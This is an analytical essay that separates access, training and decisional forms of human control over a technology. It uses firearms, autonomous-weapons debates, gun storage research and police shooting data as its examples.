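# Access, training and decision as three kinds of human control over a technology

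## The three kinds of control, and how to state a claim of control

Human control over a technology is the power of a person or group to determine whether it operates and what it does. Engineers, soldiers, lawyers and regulators use the phrase for quite different arrangements. A company may describe a machine as "under human control" because a lock keeps strangers away from it, because all its operators are trained, or because a person must approve each action it takes. Much of the writing on the subject comes from a dispute over autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human input once activated. Wood (2026) recounts how the vocabulary then spread to medicine, driverless cars and artificial intelligence generally. An ordinary firearm is far simpler than any of those systems, but it is enough to show the range of arrangements that the word "control" covers.

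### One firearm in three situations

A woman keeps a pistol in a safe at home. Only she knows the combination, and she has never fired a shot. As long as the safe stays shut, nobody can use the pistol, on purpose or by accident. If she took it out and aimed at a paper target twenty metres away, nobody could predict where the bullet would go.

A man who has practised shooting for years fires the same pistol only when he means to, and his bullets land close to where he points. This is true however he got the pistol, even if he stole it that morning.

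In the last situation, someone is holding the pistol and deciding whether to shoot a stranger who is coming up the drive in the dark. The holder can see the stranger, has some idea of who he might be and what a shot would do to him, and could still lower the pistol. The holder may have terrible aim, and the pistol may have been lying on a table within reach of everyone in the house.

The woman with the safe has *access control*, the power to determine who can operate a system and when. The man who has practised has *training-based control*, the practised ability to make a system do what the operator intends and nothing else. The person watching the drive has *decisional control*, the power to determine, for reasons one understands, whether, when and against what a system acts.

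Access control determines who can use a technology, but not what they do with it. A burglar who forces a pistol's owner to open the safe faces no further obstacle to using it. Training-based control narrows the gap between what a shooter intends and what the pistol does, whether the intention is good or bad, so a contract killer has a great deal of it. Decisional control concerns the choice of what to do, which neither access nor training determines, but it does not guarantee the outcome. A person can decide for good reasons to fire a warning shot into the ground and hit a neighbour with the ricochet.

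The words "for reasons one understands" matter in that last definition. The person with the pistol might wear an earpiece and fire whenever a voice says "now", without knowing who is speaking or what the target has done. They could stop the shot by refusing, so in a mechanical sense they settle whether the pistol fires. But they don't understand why they are firing, so they fall far short of what the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call guidance control, meaning action from a mechanism that is one's own and responds to reasons.

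Soldiers already use the word "control" for both skill and decision. In a chapter titled "Control", the U.S. Army's *Rifle and Carbine* (2016) describes the soldier as the rifle's "fire control system, ballistic computer, stabilization system, and means of mobility", and covers trigger squeeze, breathing and clearing jams. The same manual uses "weapons control status" for a leader's order about when soldiers may open fire. Under "weapons hold", they may engage only if the enemy engages them or a superior orders it. "Weapons tight" permits fire at targets they have positively identified as enemy, and "weapons free" permits fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. A soldier may therefore fire at an unidentified figure at a treeline under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight", though the soldier's breathing and trigger squeeze can stay the same. The leader and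 the soldier share the decision, since the leader sets the rule and the soldier identifies the target.

### Labels and their relatives

The three names are working labels and do not come from an established taxonomy, so an assessor will have to explain them before using them with a general or an engineer. The literature contains several related distinctions, which show why the division is reasonable and where other people would divide control differently.

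Miller (2025), writing about lethal autonomous weapons in *Ethics and Information Technology*, separates machine control from human control. Both require a controller and something controlled, and causing an effect is not enough. A billiard ball that knocks another across the table does not control it. A machine controls another device when it makes the device do things, uses data to inform what it makes the device do, selects among options according to circumstances, corrects course through feedback, and does all this with some independence from other controllers. By that standard, the targeting software of an autonomous weapon controls its gun. For human control, the controller must also understand the nature and limits of the control, including its moral significance, be able to do otherwise, and respond to reasons as reasons.

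That is close to decisional control. Miller also makes skill a condition of effective control. The controller has to know what the technology can do and be technically competent to use it, and the designers have to have built it so that a trained person can become competent. Miller also insists that control is a matter of degree. A weapon that keeps learning is less predictable, and its users have less control over it, but they may still have some. All three kinds of control are matters of degree in this way. A safe whose combination four people know still gives some access control, and a shooter who has not practised since the spring still has some skill.

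*Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on the design of AI systems, comes closer to the division into access, training and decision. It adopts the rule, from earlier work on human-machine systems, that nobody should have more authority to control a system than ability to control it, or more responsibility than authority. Its example is a driver with final authority over a fully autonomous car, who may lose track of what is happening on the road or lose driving skill through lack of practice. The driver then still has the authority but is less able to use it. Ability in this sense is roughly training-based control plus awareness at the moment of use. Authority is the degree to which an agent has the means to exercise control, and it combines access and decision, which can belong to different people when the technology is a firearm. The owner of a gun safe can decide who gets to shoot without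 deciding on any shot, while a sentry decides on shots but may have no say over who else carries a rifle.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collects several definitions of control from other fields. In military doctrine, control is the authority a commander exercises over the activities of subordinate organisations. In management, it is the process by which managers make sure that the people under them carry out a strategy. Control engineers use the word more narrowly, to mean making an output behave as desired by manipulating an input. A general and an engineer could therefore agree that a missile battery is "under control" while the general is thinking of a chain of command and the engineer of a steady signal. US military usage also distinguishes positive control, which assures that forces carry out authorised orders, from negative control, which prevents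 unauthorised use.

### Completing the sentence

Before asking whether a claim of control is true, an assessor has to establish what it means by completing the sentence *this person controls this aspect of this system, over this period*. "The system is under human control" leaves out the person, the aspect and the period, and people who hear it tend to assume whatever would reassure them.

The first blank is the controller, the person or group said to have control. There are at least four candidates. The first is the designer, who decides how hard a pistol's trigger is to pull and whether there is a safety catch. Those choices affect every copy sold, but the designer cannot stop a particular shot, whereas the second candidate, the operator, can. The third is a government, which decides who may buy a pistol and where people may carry one, but is not present when anyone draws it. The fourth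 is the subject, the person the pistol is pointed at. Subjects usually control little, but what they can do to change the outcome, such as running, shouting or showing empty hands, is still part of who controls what. The controller can also be a group. Miller points out that people acting together set missions, rules of engagement and operating procedures, and Chin and colleagues count companies and even loosely bounded research communities as possible controllers.

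The *aspect* of control is the part of a system or its use that someone controls. A person may control the inputs, such as the ammunition in a pistol or the records that a piece of software receives. They may control the outputs, such as the shot, the turn of a steering wheel, or the label "high risk" on a traveller's file. Or they may control the contexts of use, as a range officer does by allowing pistols only on the firing line. If the system learns, someone also controls the training data by selecting it, long before any operator sees the machine. A person can control one of these aspects without controlling the others. The *scope* of control is what the control covers (the device, its outputs or their results in the world) and how long it lasts.

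People leave out the period more often than any other part of the claim, and it can matter a great deal, as it did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Henderson v. United States* (2015). Tony Henderson, a Border Patrol agent, had to surrender his guns as a condition of bail and then pleaded guilty to distributing marijuana. Federal law forbids anyone convicted of a felony to possess a firearm. After prison he asked the FBI, which was holding the guns, to transfer them to a friend who had agreed to buy them. The FBI refused because it believed the transfer would give Henderson "constructive possession", a legal term for having the power and the intent to control an object in someone else's custody. The government argued that merely choosing the first recipient was an exercise of control, because it determined who would next have access to the guns.

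The Court disagreed. It asked whether Henderson would be able to use the guns, or direct their use, after the transfer. Until then, law enforcement officers would have sole custody of them in an evidence vault. Afterwards, an independent buyer alone would decide where to store them, when to lend them and how to use them. Henderson's nomination of a buyer was a real but very brief form of access control. It needed a court's approval and gave him no say after the transfer. If the buyer were willing to give the guns back or follow his instructions, however, Henderson would control them even if he never touched them.

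Ordinary claims of control look rather different once someone has filled in the blanks:

| What people say | The completed claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| "The gun is locked away." | The owner settles who can pick up this pistol, while it is in the safe and nobody else has the combination. | Access |
| "He knows how to handle it." | The shooter can hit what he aims at with this pistol, at distances he has practised, for as long as he keeps practising. | Training |
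| "The leader has control of the fire." | The leader settles which kinds of target the unit may engage, until the next order. | Decision, shared with each soldier |
| "The driver can always take over." | The driver can take back the steering of this car at any time in the journey, if she is paying attention and still knows how to drive. | Decision, dependent on training |

An assessor should check the conditions in the middle column first. For example, the last claim is false if the driver is asleep, but someone who read only the short version would have no reason to ask whether the driver is awake.

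### The weapon and where the bullets land

A person can control a device without controlling the results of using it. Writers disagree about which of these should be called control more than they disagree about any other choice of aspect.

In Wood's example, someone fires a gun blindly into the air. Wood accepts that the shooter lacks meaningful control over exactly where the bullets land, but holds that the shooter very clearly has meaningful control over the weapon and is exercising it in "grossly negligent, dangerous, and criminal ways". He argues that anyone who denies this must also say that a shooter loses control whenever wind pushes a bullet off course, and such a concept of control would not be much use.

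His claim about the weapon is correct but incomplete. The gun fires when the shooter pulls the trigger and stops when the shooter stops, and nobody else is in a position to use it. But the shooter doesn't fully meet the definition of decisional control, having decided whether and when the gun fires but not what it fires at. The example also doesn't show whether the shooter has any skill, since a complete beginner could fire blindly into the air about as well as a marksman.

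The argument from wind is weaker. Wind moves bullets, but shooters can partly correct for it. Soldiers using the Army manual learn to picture a clock face with the target at twelve and to judge the wind by the hour it blows from. Wind from between two and four o'clock, or between eight and ten, has its full effect. A ten-mile-an-hour wind from one o'clock has about the effect of a five-mile-an-hour wind from the side. The soldier then aims into the wind by a corresponding amount. The correction is imperfect, and according to the manual, the wind at the soldier's position may differ from the wind along the bullet's path. So a skilled shooter on a gusty day loses some control over where the bullet lands but regains part of it by adjusting their aim. Someone firing blindly has no point of aim to correct. If control comes in degrees, as Miller holds, we can say that the blind shooter has almost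 no control over the results without also having to say that wind takes away all control from other shooters. Wood's argument works only against people who think control is all or nothing.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. The goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so humanity does not control the sunrise. Winning the lottery is possible, but it doesn't count as control because nobody can reliably do it without cheating. They reject the idea that control is always control *over* some object, since a farmer who has a splendid harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry.

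Whether the blind shooter is in control then depends on what the shooter wants. A shooter who only wants to make a loud noise at a wedding succeeds every time. But if the shooter also wants nobody to get hurt, the shooter doesn't control that outcome, even on nights when all the bullets land in a field, because they land there by chance. Wood could agree with Chin and colleagues on every physical fact of the case, but Wood is asking whether the gun responds to the shooter, while Chin and colleagues are asking whether the shooter achieves the goal.

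People can also control a result without controlling the technology. A householder may reliably keep burglars out with a good front door, even if the pistol in the safe has rusted and no longer works. Similarly, Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling AI systems. They add that people can lose control of such things through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it.

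Neither usage suits every assessment. An assessor should establish control of the device when asking whose act a shot was, or whether a machine may go off by itself, but such control is a poor guide to whether bystanders are safe. The goal-based definition deals with results directly, but Chin and colleagues let the goal-setter and the context determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", so control is easy to achieve for anyone with modest goals. An operator whose only goal is that the machine does not explode can be fully in control of it by this standard while it does a great deal of damage. Someone assessing a claim of this type should therefore ask who set the goal and how often the controller may miss it, and should ask the people nearby whether they share it.

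### "Meaningful human control" and the loop

Richard Moyes, of the non-governmental organisation Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he called on the British government to support regulation of autonomous weapons. He wanted such control over "individual attacks". Wood notes that neither Moyes nor Article 36 gave more than a brief account of what this required. Five years later, two philosophers of technology, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, still complained that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of it. The phrase means human control that is more than nominal, but people dispute what else it means. The United Nations expert group on these weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states had come to find the older wording too political.

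According to Article 36 (2016), the phrase rests on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have substantive human control.

The United States has used almost the same example to argue for a different word. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes its statement that an operator might have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon system and yet be "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the system recommends. Such an operator would exercise little if any judgment, so American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "control". Article 36 and the United States agree about what is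 wrong with the operator, but Article 36 says that there is no real control, while the United States says that there is control without judgment. In the terms used here, the operator has access and perhaps training, but lacks decisional control.

Miller points out that "meaningful" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the control is effective, or that the controller uses it in a morally acceptable way, or is at least a morally responsible person. The man firing into the air has meaningful control of his gun in the effective sense, but not if the word requires him to use it rightly. People can disagree about whether a weapon is under meaningful human control without noticing that they are using the word in different senses.

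People in this debate also sort systems by the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system picks a target and acts on it. With a human *in the loop*, a person takes part in each decision, and a weapon fires only after someone decides it should. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts unaided, but a person can override it as it runs. A system is *off the loop* (Miller says "out of the loop") if nobody can guide or override it after launch. Miller considers off-the-loop lethal weapons unacceptable, whereas Wood argues that people can control them through limits set beforehand.

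The loop terms describe an opportunity to decide. An assessor cannot tell from them whether the person at the console understands the situation, has had any training, or is supposed to be there. Anyone using these terms also needs to state the period they cover, as with any other claim of control. Miller distinguishes what a weapon's design allows from how people use it in a particular engagement. A weapon built to run without human involvement might also have a mode in which an operator approves every shot, and its commanders choose between the two before the engagement begins.

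## Judging access control: who is able to use the system

The owner of the pistol in the safe does not need to know anything about the people she keeps out, or predict what they would do with it. A curious child, a drunk guest and a burglar all fail to fire it because none of them has the combination. The lock prevents everything such people could do with this pistol, including some good things. If her brother hears an intruder while she is away, he cannot get at the pistol either.

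The safe has no effect once its door is open, and it doesn't affect anything that was never inside it, such as a gun that a burglar brings.

### Whether exclusion deserves the name "control"

Keeping people away from a thing is arguably different from controlling it. The woman who has never fired a shot cannot make the pistol do anything in particular. Under Chin and colleagues' goal-based definition, the only goal she can reliably achieve with it is that nobody uses it. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Henderson*, where it declined to treat choosing who would get the guns next as control of the guns.

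Privacy scholars have had much the same argument about personal information. Lazaro and Le Métayer (2015), in a review of what "control" means in data protection law and computer science, describe two camps. One follows the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who in 1890 defined privacy as a right to be let alone. The other defines privacy as the power to decide what happens to information about oneself, including the power to share it. A castaway alone on an island has complete privacy under the first definition but not under the second, because he cannot choose whom to confide in.

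Lazaro and Le Métayer point out that the two camps are closer than they look, because limiting other people's access requires some control over the boundary. They also warn that the word "control" loses much of its meaning if it covers every power to limit access, a warning that applies to locks.

The best test of access control is whether somebody can change who is able to use the system. Nobody controls a pistol at the bottom of a lake, or one locked in a safe whose combination everyone has forgotten, even though both are out of everyone's reach. But a woman who keeps a pistol in a safe and knows the combination can share it with her brother and later change it to shut him out. She controls who can use the pistol, and a claim of access control is sound as long as it claims no more than that. An assessor should object when someone says that a weapon is "under control" and can point only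 to a lock.

Sometimes a designer builds a boundary into a system, and the person it protects cannot move it. Lazaro and Le Métayer give the example of an electricity meter that works out the bill on the customer's own equipment, so the supplier learns only the customer's quarterly fee. The customer does nothing to bring this about. Lazaro and Le Métayer suggest that we can see such a design as collective control, since some authority chose it on behalf of all the customers, which would make the authority the controller.

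### The access matrix

Computer scientists record who may do what in an *access matrix*, which Butler Lampson introduced in 1971. Each row stands for a person (or a program), each column for an object, and each cell lists the operations that the person may perform on the object. In symbols, person *s* may perform operation *r* on object *o* only if *r* belongs to the set *A*[*s*, *o*]. A household with a gun safe might have this one:

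| | Safe | Pistol | Ammunition | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | open, close | carry, load, fire, lend | buy, take out | use, change, share |
| Husband | open, close | carry | none | use |
| Daughter, 15 | none | fire, at the range with her mother | none | none |
| Visiting friend | none | none | none | none |

The column for the combination deserves the most attention, because anyone who can share or change the combination can change the other entries in the table. The husband is not permitted to share it, but he knows it, so he is able to tell the friend. An assessor should therefore fill in the table twice, first with what each person is permitted to do and then with what each is able to do.

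In homes with teenagers, the two versions often differ. In *Parent and Adolescent Reports of Adolescent Access to Household Firearms* (2021), 33.9% of the adolescents surveyed said they could get to a loaded gun at home in under five minutes, and another 17.4% said they could within an hour. *Parental Firearm Storage and Their Teens’ Perceived Firearm Access in US Households* (2025) covers 487 pairs of parents and teenagers. Of the teenagers, 52.1% said they could reach and load a gun at home, and 70% of the gun-owning parents kept at least one gun unlocked or loaded.

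Locking up every gun narrows the gap but does not close it. *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide* (MacAllister, Miller and Swanson, 2025) cites a survey of adolescents in homes where all the guns were locked. Nearly a quarter of them could get a loaded gun in under five minutes, and most of their parents believed the child could never do so without an adult's help. Those parents would have left the child's cell in the matrix empty, although the correct entry was "load, fire".

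Computer security also distinguishes access systems by who fills in the matrix. Under *discretionary access control*, the owner of an object sets the rules for it, as the woman does when she gives her husband the combination. Under *mandatory access control*, an administrator sets the rules, and the owner cannot relax them. Henderson's guns were under mandatory control while the FBI held them. He still owned them, but he could not open the evidence vault or authorise a friend to open it. An assessor told that access is restricted should ask which kind of control applies, because under discretionary control any owner can let other people use what they own.

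A legal ban by itself changes only what people are permitted to do, so it is not mandatory control. A felon who is banned from possessing guns is still able to pick up a pistol that his sister leaves on the kitchen table.

*Usage control* continues after someone gains access. Lazaro and Le Métayer explain that computer scientists developed it partly to enforce copyright, for example by limiting how long or how many times a customer may use a file. A shooting range similarly controls the use of a rented pistol by issuing ten rounds, allowing firing only from the line and taking the pistol back at closing time. A safe offers no usage control, so if the woman lends her pistol to a cousin "for the weekend, and only for targets", she has to trust him to keep to the terms.

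She could avoid relying on trust if the pistol itself enforced the terms, but then someone other than the user would need power over it. Lazaro and Le Métayer describe the same trade-off in "trusted computing", where a manufacturer builds a secret key into a computer so that it handles data only in approved ways. The user loses some control over the machine to the manufacturer and software providers.

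### From the safe to the gun that blocks a shot

A safe restricts who can use a pistol only while the pistol is locked inside. Once someone enters the combination and takes it out, anyone who holds it, not just the person who opened the safe, can fire it until somebody puts it back.

A trigger lock covers the trigger so that nobody can pull it until someone with the key removes the lock. In the matrix, the lock removes "fire" from the cells of everyone without a key but leaves "carry", so a visitor can still walk out of the house with the locked pistol. Once someone unlocks it, the pistol works for anybody, just as it does outside the safe.

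A smart gun checks at the moment of use whether the person holding it is authorised. It is locked by default. When someone picks it up, a sensor tests for a sign of an authorised user, and if the sensor detects one, a small actuator releases the mechanism. Portnoi and Shen (2014) describe several designs in *Wireless-Delimited Secure Zones with Encrypted Attribute-Based Broadcast for Safe Firearms*. The iGun responds to a special ring on the shooter's hand, and the Armatix to a radio wristwatch on which the user can enter a PIN. A prototype from the New Jersey Institute of Technology uses pressure sensors in the handle to measure the user's grip. Ilana Cohen, a legal scholar who uses the Biofire Smart Gun as a test case, describes a shift from radio devices to biometric ones, which check the user's body.

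That shift changes who is in the matrix. A ring authorises anyone who wears it, so the owner can lend it and must keep track of it as she would a key, whereas she cannot lend her grip. Either design stops a burglar who finds the gun on a bedside table from firing it, while a safe gives no protection if someone has left it open. But neither design restrains the owner, who passes the check whether she is defending herself or shooting someone in a quarrel.

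Portnoi and Shen's own design also checks where the gun is. A government authority gives each gun a secret key that encodes attributes of the gun and its owner, such as "shooting range" for an ordinary civilian or "court of justice" for a guard. A transmitter in a place such as a shopping mall broadcasts a message encrypted under a policy *f*, which is a formula over attributes. A gun with attributes *A* can decrypt the message only if *f*(*A*) = 1, and a gun that cannot decrypt it treats the place as unsafe for firing. The gun does not need to transmit, which saves its battery, and nobody needs a list of every gun owner in the country. The rule is mandatory because the owner does not choose her attributes, and it is a form of usage control because it keeps applying as the gun moves from place to place.

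The gun's response in an unsafe place depends on its mode. In "advisory" mode, it vibrates and shows a light but will still fire. In "full lock" mode, an actuator can stop it from firing, and in "off" mode it works as a purely mechanical pistol. The user can select the mode in software or on a PIN panel, so anyone who can choose "off" can suspend all of these controls.

The most ambitious proposal would restrict what a gun can be fired at. In *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?*, an essay on the legal website Verfassungsblog, Zaid Al-Ali (2026) argues for "limited-target firearms", which would use AI to block shots at plainly illegal targets. When the shooter takes aim, software would classify the target and lock the trigger if the target is in a prohibited category. Otherwise the shooter would decide as before. Al-Ali's example is a soldier who panics and fires at a shadow that turns out to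 be a child. Al-Ali thinks that if the trigger locked, the soldier would be very unlikely to draw a sidearm and kill the child deliberately. Al-Ali would start with research funding and government purchasing, and would make the feature compulsory in new civilian and military firearms only if it proved reliable.

Parts of the idea are older. Portnoi and Shen's conceptual gun has a front-facing camera to help detect invalid targets. They also report that Armatix planned a system to deactivate its pistol when the gun was not on target.

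Al-Ali's rule can be written as an entry in an access matrix: this person may fire this pistol, except at a child. Whether the exception applies depends on what is in front of the barrel when the shooter aims, while the other entries depend on facts that someone can settle beforehand, such as who holds the ring or where the mall is. A limited-target firearm therefore takes away some of the shooter's decisional control over what to shoot at. Al-Ali concedes this, writing that agency is "partially removed from the user".

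So the proposal goes beyond access control and begins to take over the decision, because the gun can prevent a shot, although it cannot start one. The software does not gain the decisional control that the shooter loses, because it does not understand why anyone should not shoot a child. If anyone gains that control, the people who chose the prohibited categories do, and they decided for every user at once, without seeing any of the situations.

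Al-Ali defends this by comparing it to two devices that the law already requires. Oxygen tanks have valves that do not fit the regulators for other gases, so nobody can connect a patient to the wrong gas. Cars have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted in time. The valve is close to pure exclusion, since it either fits or doesn't and no sensor assesses the patient. A limited-target firearm is more like the brakes, because it depends on sensing the scene. It is more intrusive than the brakes, though, because it would block a shot the user meant to fire, rather than make up for a failure to act.

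Al-Ali replies that targeting civilians is unambiguously wrong, so the shooter loses no freedom worth keeping. This is convincing for a gunman in a school corridor, but much less so for a householder who sees a stranger coming up the drive in the dark. Whether the householder may lawfully shoot depends on what the stranger is about to do, and a camera can't establish that. The proposal therefore suits cases in which the target's visible category is enough to decide whether the gun should fire. Even in those cases, Al-Ali accepts that software will sometimes misjudge people because of their height, their posture or the lighting, and argues that lawmakers should look at the total reduction in harm. This is a fair standard, but accepting such errors contradicts the essay's claim that a physical block "entirely eliminates" accidental and negligent harm, since a gun that mistook a child for an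 adult would still fire.

### What the storage studies found

The best-known study of locks, *Gun storage practices and risk of youth suicide and unintentional firearm injuries* (Grossman and colleagues, 2005), compared two groups of guns. The first group was 106 firearms with which someone under 20 had shot themselves, on purpose or by accident, or had accidentally shot someone else. The second was 480 firearms from other households, which the researchers found through random telephone calls. The odds that a gun had been locked up were 73% lower for the guns in the shootings (odds ratio 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.45). These guns were also less likely to have been unloaded (odds ratio 0.30), and their ammunition was less likely to have been locked away (odds ratio 0.39).

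These large differences fit the idea that locks keep young people from guns, but they do not prove that locks account for them entirely. Parents who lock up their guns may also supervise their children more closely, and the researchers relied on what household members told them about storage, in many cases after a death.

Matthew Miller, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Firearm Storage and Firearm Suicide*, avoided part of this problem by comparing 606 people who died by firearm suicide with 119 who died by suicide using other means. All died in the United States in 1993 and had lived in homes with guns. A lock on a gun does not block access to other methods, so if locks work, locked storage should be less common among those who died by firearm than among the others. Among adults it was not, with an odds ratio of 1.15 and an interval from 0.67 to 1.95, which is consistent with no effect.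 Among people aged 15 to 20, all seven who died by other means came from homes where every gun was locked, while 26 of the 43 who died by firearm came from homes with an unlocked gun. These numbers are very small, but they agree with the result of Grossman and colleagues.

Matthew Miller and colleagues' explanation is that adults in these homes usually have the key or the combination. A lock protects only people who can't open it, and the adult at greatest risk is often the one who bought the safe. The researchers conclude that prevention among adults should aim to reduce access to guns instead of changing how people store them at home. In terms of the matrix, someone other than the adult at risk has to control access to the gun.

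Child-access prevention laws are meant to get more owners to lock up their guns by making them legally liable if a child could reach one. By the start of 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had such a law in some form, according to MacAllister and colleagues. *The Science of Gun Policy* (RAND, 2026), the fifth and last scheduled edition of the research organisation's review of the evidence on gun laws, covers 18 types of policy and 207 studies. According to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), RAND gives its highest grade, "supportive", to the evidence that child-access prevention laws reduce firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among young people. The evidence is strongest for laws that penalise negligent storage itself, even if no child gets hold of the gun.

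That grade reflects confidence that the laws help, but their effect may still be small. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, a RAND study of six classes of gun law, ranked child-access laws as the most likely to reduce firearm deaths, but found that the effects of individual policies were generally small and quite uncertain.

MacAllister and colleagues think that earlier researchers overestimated the effect of gun storage laws on suicide. They started from a study in which the laws were associated with a 13% fall in the rate of adolescent firearm suicide (a rate ratio of 0.87) and a 9% fall in adolescent suicide by other means (0.913). Because gun storage laws should hardly affect suicide by other means, they treated the second fall as a sign that something else was lowering suicide in those states. Adjusting for it amounts to dividing 0.87 by 0.913, which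 gives about 0.95, a fall of 5%. When they used adult firearm suicide as the comparison instead, the fall was 8%. The confidence intervals for both adjusted estimates include no effect.

The correction goes too far if the laws prevent some of the other deaths, for instance because one suicide can prompt more. But other evidence also suggests that the effect is small. MacAllister and colleagues cite survey research in which about half of gun owners did not know whether their state had such a law, and owners in states with one were no more likely to secure their guns. In *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US*, Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues (2026) still describe it as unclear whether the laws influence storage. There is therefore better evidence that locking up guns makes teenagers safer than that the laws get owners to do it.

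### Questions for an assessor

An assessor should begin by asking who has a means of access, whether that is a key, a combination, a ring, a password, or the power to reset any of these. For an electronic lock, this may include the manufacturer and whoever administers the software. For Portnoi and Shen's gun, it includes everyone who can switch it to "off". It helps to ask several people separately. *Are household firearms stored safely?*, a telephone survey study, notes that people who live with a gun owner may not know how the guns in their home are stored.

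Some people do not hold a key but could obtain one, including anyone who lives or works with a key holder and anyone who can order a key holder to hand it over. In the surveys of teenagers, parents who felt sure that their children could not reach a gun were often wrong, which suggests asking the people who are supposed to be excluded whether they could get access.

The assessor should also find out how the controller would notice a loss. An owner can see that a key is missing, but may have no sign that someone has overheard the combination. If she opens her safe only twice a year, she might not discover for six months that the pistol has gone. Lazaro and Le Métayer recommend that organisations handling personal data keep a secure log of events and let independent auditors check it. A safe that records each opening gives its owner some of the same protection, but only if someone reads the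 log and can change the combination.

Finally, the assessor should consider how long authorised access takes. An owner who keeps a pistol for self-defence wants it within seconds, but a delay may save someone in a short-lived crisis. Napoletano reports that RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods for buying a gun reduce firearm suicides. Coded locks on nuclear weapons involve the same conflict between keeping unauthorised people out and letting authorised people in quickly. The assessor should time an authorised person opening the lock in realistic conditions, at night and without warning, and ask whether anyone has started leaving the safe open because they find the lock too slow.

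## Judging control through training: whether the user can make the system do what is intended

An owner who can open her safe in five seconds in the dark still has to use the pistol inside. If she has never fired a shot, she will probably miss, even if she reaches the pistol quickly. Whether she has trained control of the pistol depends on whether it would do what she intended if she tried to use it.

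### Skill as an ability

Philosophers often analyse an ability as a conditional, so that a person can do something if they would do it when they tried. Training-based control fits this analysis with two additions. The operator has to succeed in most attempts, because a beginner can hit a bullseye by luck. The claim also has to specify where and when the attempts take place. An operator therefore has this kind of control if, *across a specified range of conditions, they would usually get the intended result, and nothing else, if they tried*.

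The conditional analysis has a well-known weakness. Someone with a paralysing fear of spiders would succeed in picking one up if she tried, but she cannot bring herself to try. A good shot who freezes when a burglar comes through the window is in the same position. He would hit the burglar if he tried, but he has no control of the pistol at that moment. Trained control therefore has to include the ability to try. A test on a quiet firing line cannot detect whether someone lacks this ability under threat, because everyone there is calm enough to try.

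A single figure for someone's skill can be badly misleading, because skill varies with conditions. Let *p*(*c*) be the operator's chance of success in condition *c*, and *w*(*c*) the share of real uses that happen in that condition. The operator's overall reliability is the sum of *w*(*c*) × *p*(*c*) over all conditions. Suppose a shooter hits 95% of the time in daylight at a still target, and 30% of the time at night at a moving one. If nine out of ten real uses would happen at night, her reliability is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.30, or about 37%, although a daylight test would put it at 95%.

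### Handling, prediction, limits and restraint

Trained control has at least four parts. Handling is the physical part, such as gripping, aiming, squeezing the trigger and clearing a jam. Prediction is knowing what the device will do in response. Recognizing limits is knowing when one's handling and predictions stop being reliable. Restraint is being able to keep the device from acting, or to stop it once it has started.

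People can have some of these without the others. A competitive shooter may handle a borrowed pistol well, but if its trigger is lighter than his own pistol's, it may fire before he expects. A gunsmith with a tremor can predict where a clamped pistol would put every bullet, but could not hit even a large target with the same pistol in his hand. A householder who shoots accurately at ten metres may not know that a bullet can pass through an interior wall into a bedroom. An excellent marksman who rests his finger on the trigger may fire by accident if a slamming door startles him.

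Restraint is the hardest of the four to separate from decisional control. Not shooting is a decision, but carrying it out under stress with a loaded pistol takes skill. *What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot?*, by Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues, compares 207 shootings by Dallas police officers with 1,702 incidents in which officers drew their guns but did not shoot at the suspect. The incidents without a shooting made up 89% of the total, and a record of hits and misses would omit them.

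An officer may also fire exactly as intended and be wrong to do so. According to the LAPD's *2024 Los Angeles Police Department Use of Force Year-End Review*, 14 of the 66 findings on lethal force from the department's 2023 shootings were that the officer had acted outside policy, and better marksmanship would not have changed those findings.

### Police officers on the range and on the street

Police officers are a good test of how far skill carries over from one set of conditions to another, because they have to pass shooting tests and their departments keep records of real shootings. *Shooting the Dallas PD qualification course of fire*, by the firearms school KR Training, describes the Dallas test. Officers fire 50 rounds. At three yards, they draw and fire five rounds in ten seconds with the stronger hand, then five more in ten seconds with the other, before a stage at seven yards. Each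 round scores up to five points and the pass mark is 200 out of 250, so an officer could miss completely ten times and still pass.

Donner and Popovich (2018), in *Hitting (or missing) the mark*, examined 149 Dallas shootings from 2003 to 2017 in which one officer fired at one suspect, out of 231 shootings in the city's data. According to Pistol Wizard's *Police Shooting Stats*, a compilation of such research, the officers hit the suspect at least once in 54% of these shootings, and 35% of all the shots struck.

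More recent figures from Los Angeles are similar. The LAPD counts the rounds that struck their intended targets:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shootings | 27 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 29 |
| Rounds fired | 156 | 175 | 215 | 330 | 303 |
| Hits | 29 | 80 | 77 | 83 | 83 |
| Hit rate | 19% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 27% |

Over the five years, officers hit with 352 of 1,179 rounds, or 30%. This count excludes the rounds from one 2022 shooting because of a prosecution. The hit rate varies a lot from year to year, partly because a few long shoot-outs account for many of the rounds. In 2024, officers fired 51 or more rounds in each of two incidents, which together made up at least a third of that year's total. In 16 of the other incidents that year, they fired five rounds or fewer.

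The 80% pass mark in Dallas cannot fairly be compared directly with a street hit rate of 35%, because the pass mark is a percentage of points and the hit rate is a percentage of bullets. Suspects also run, hide and shoot back, and perhaps no amount of training would get an officer to 80% against them. The gap shows that a range score is a poor estimate of how often an officer will hit someone in the street. But the test could still be useful if the officers who do best on the range also do best in the street.

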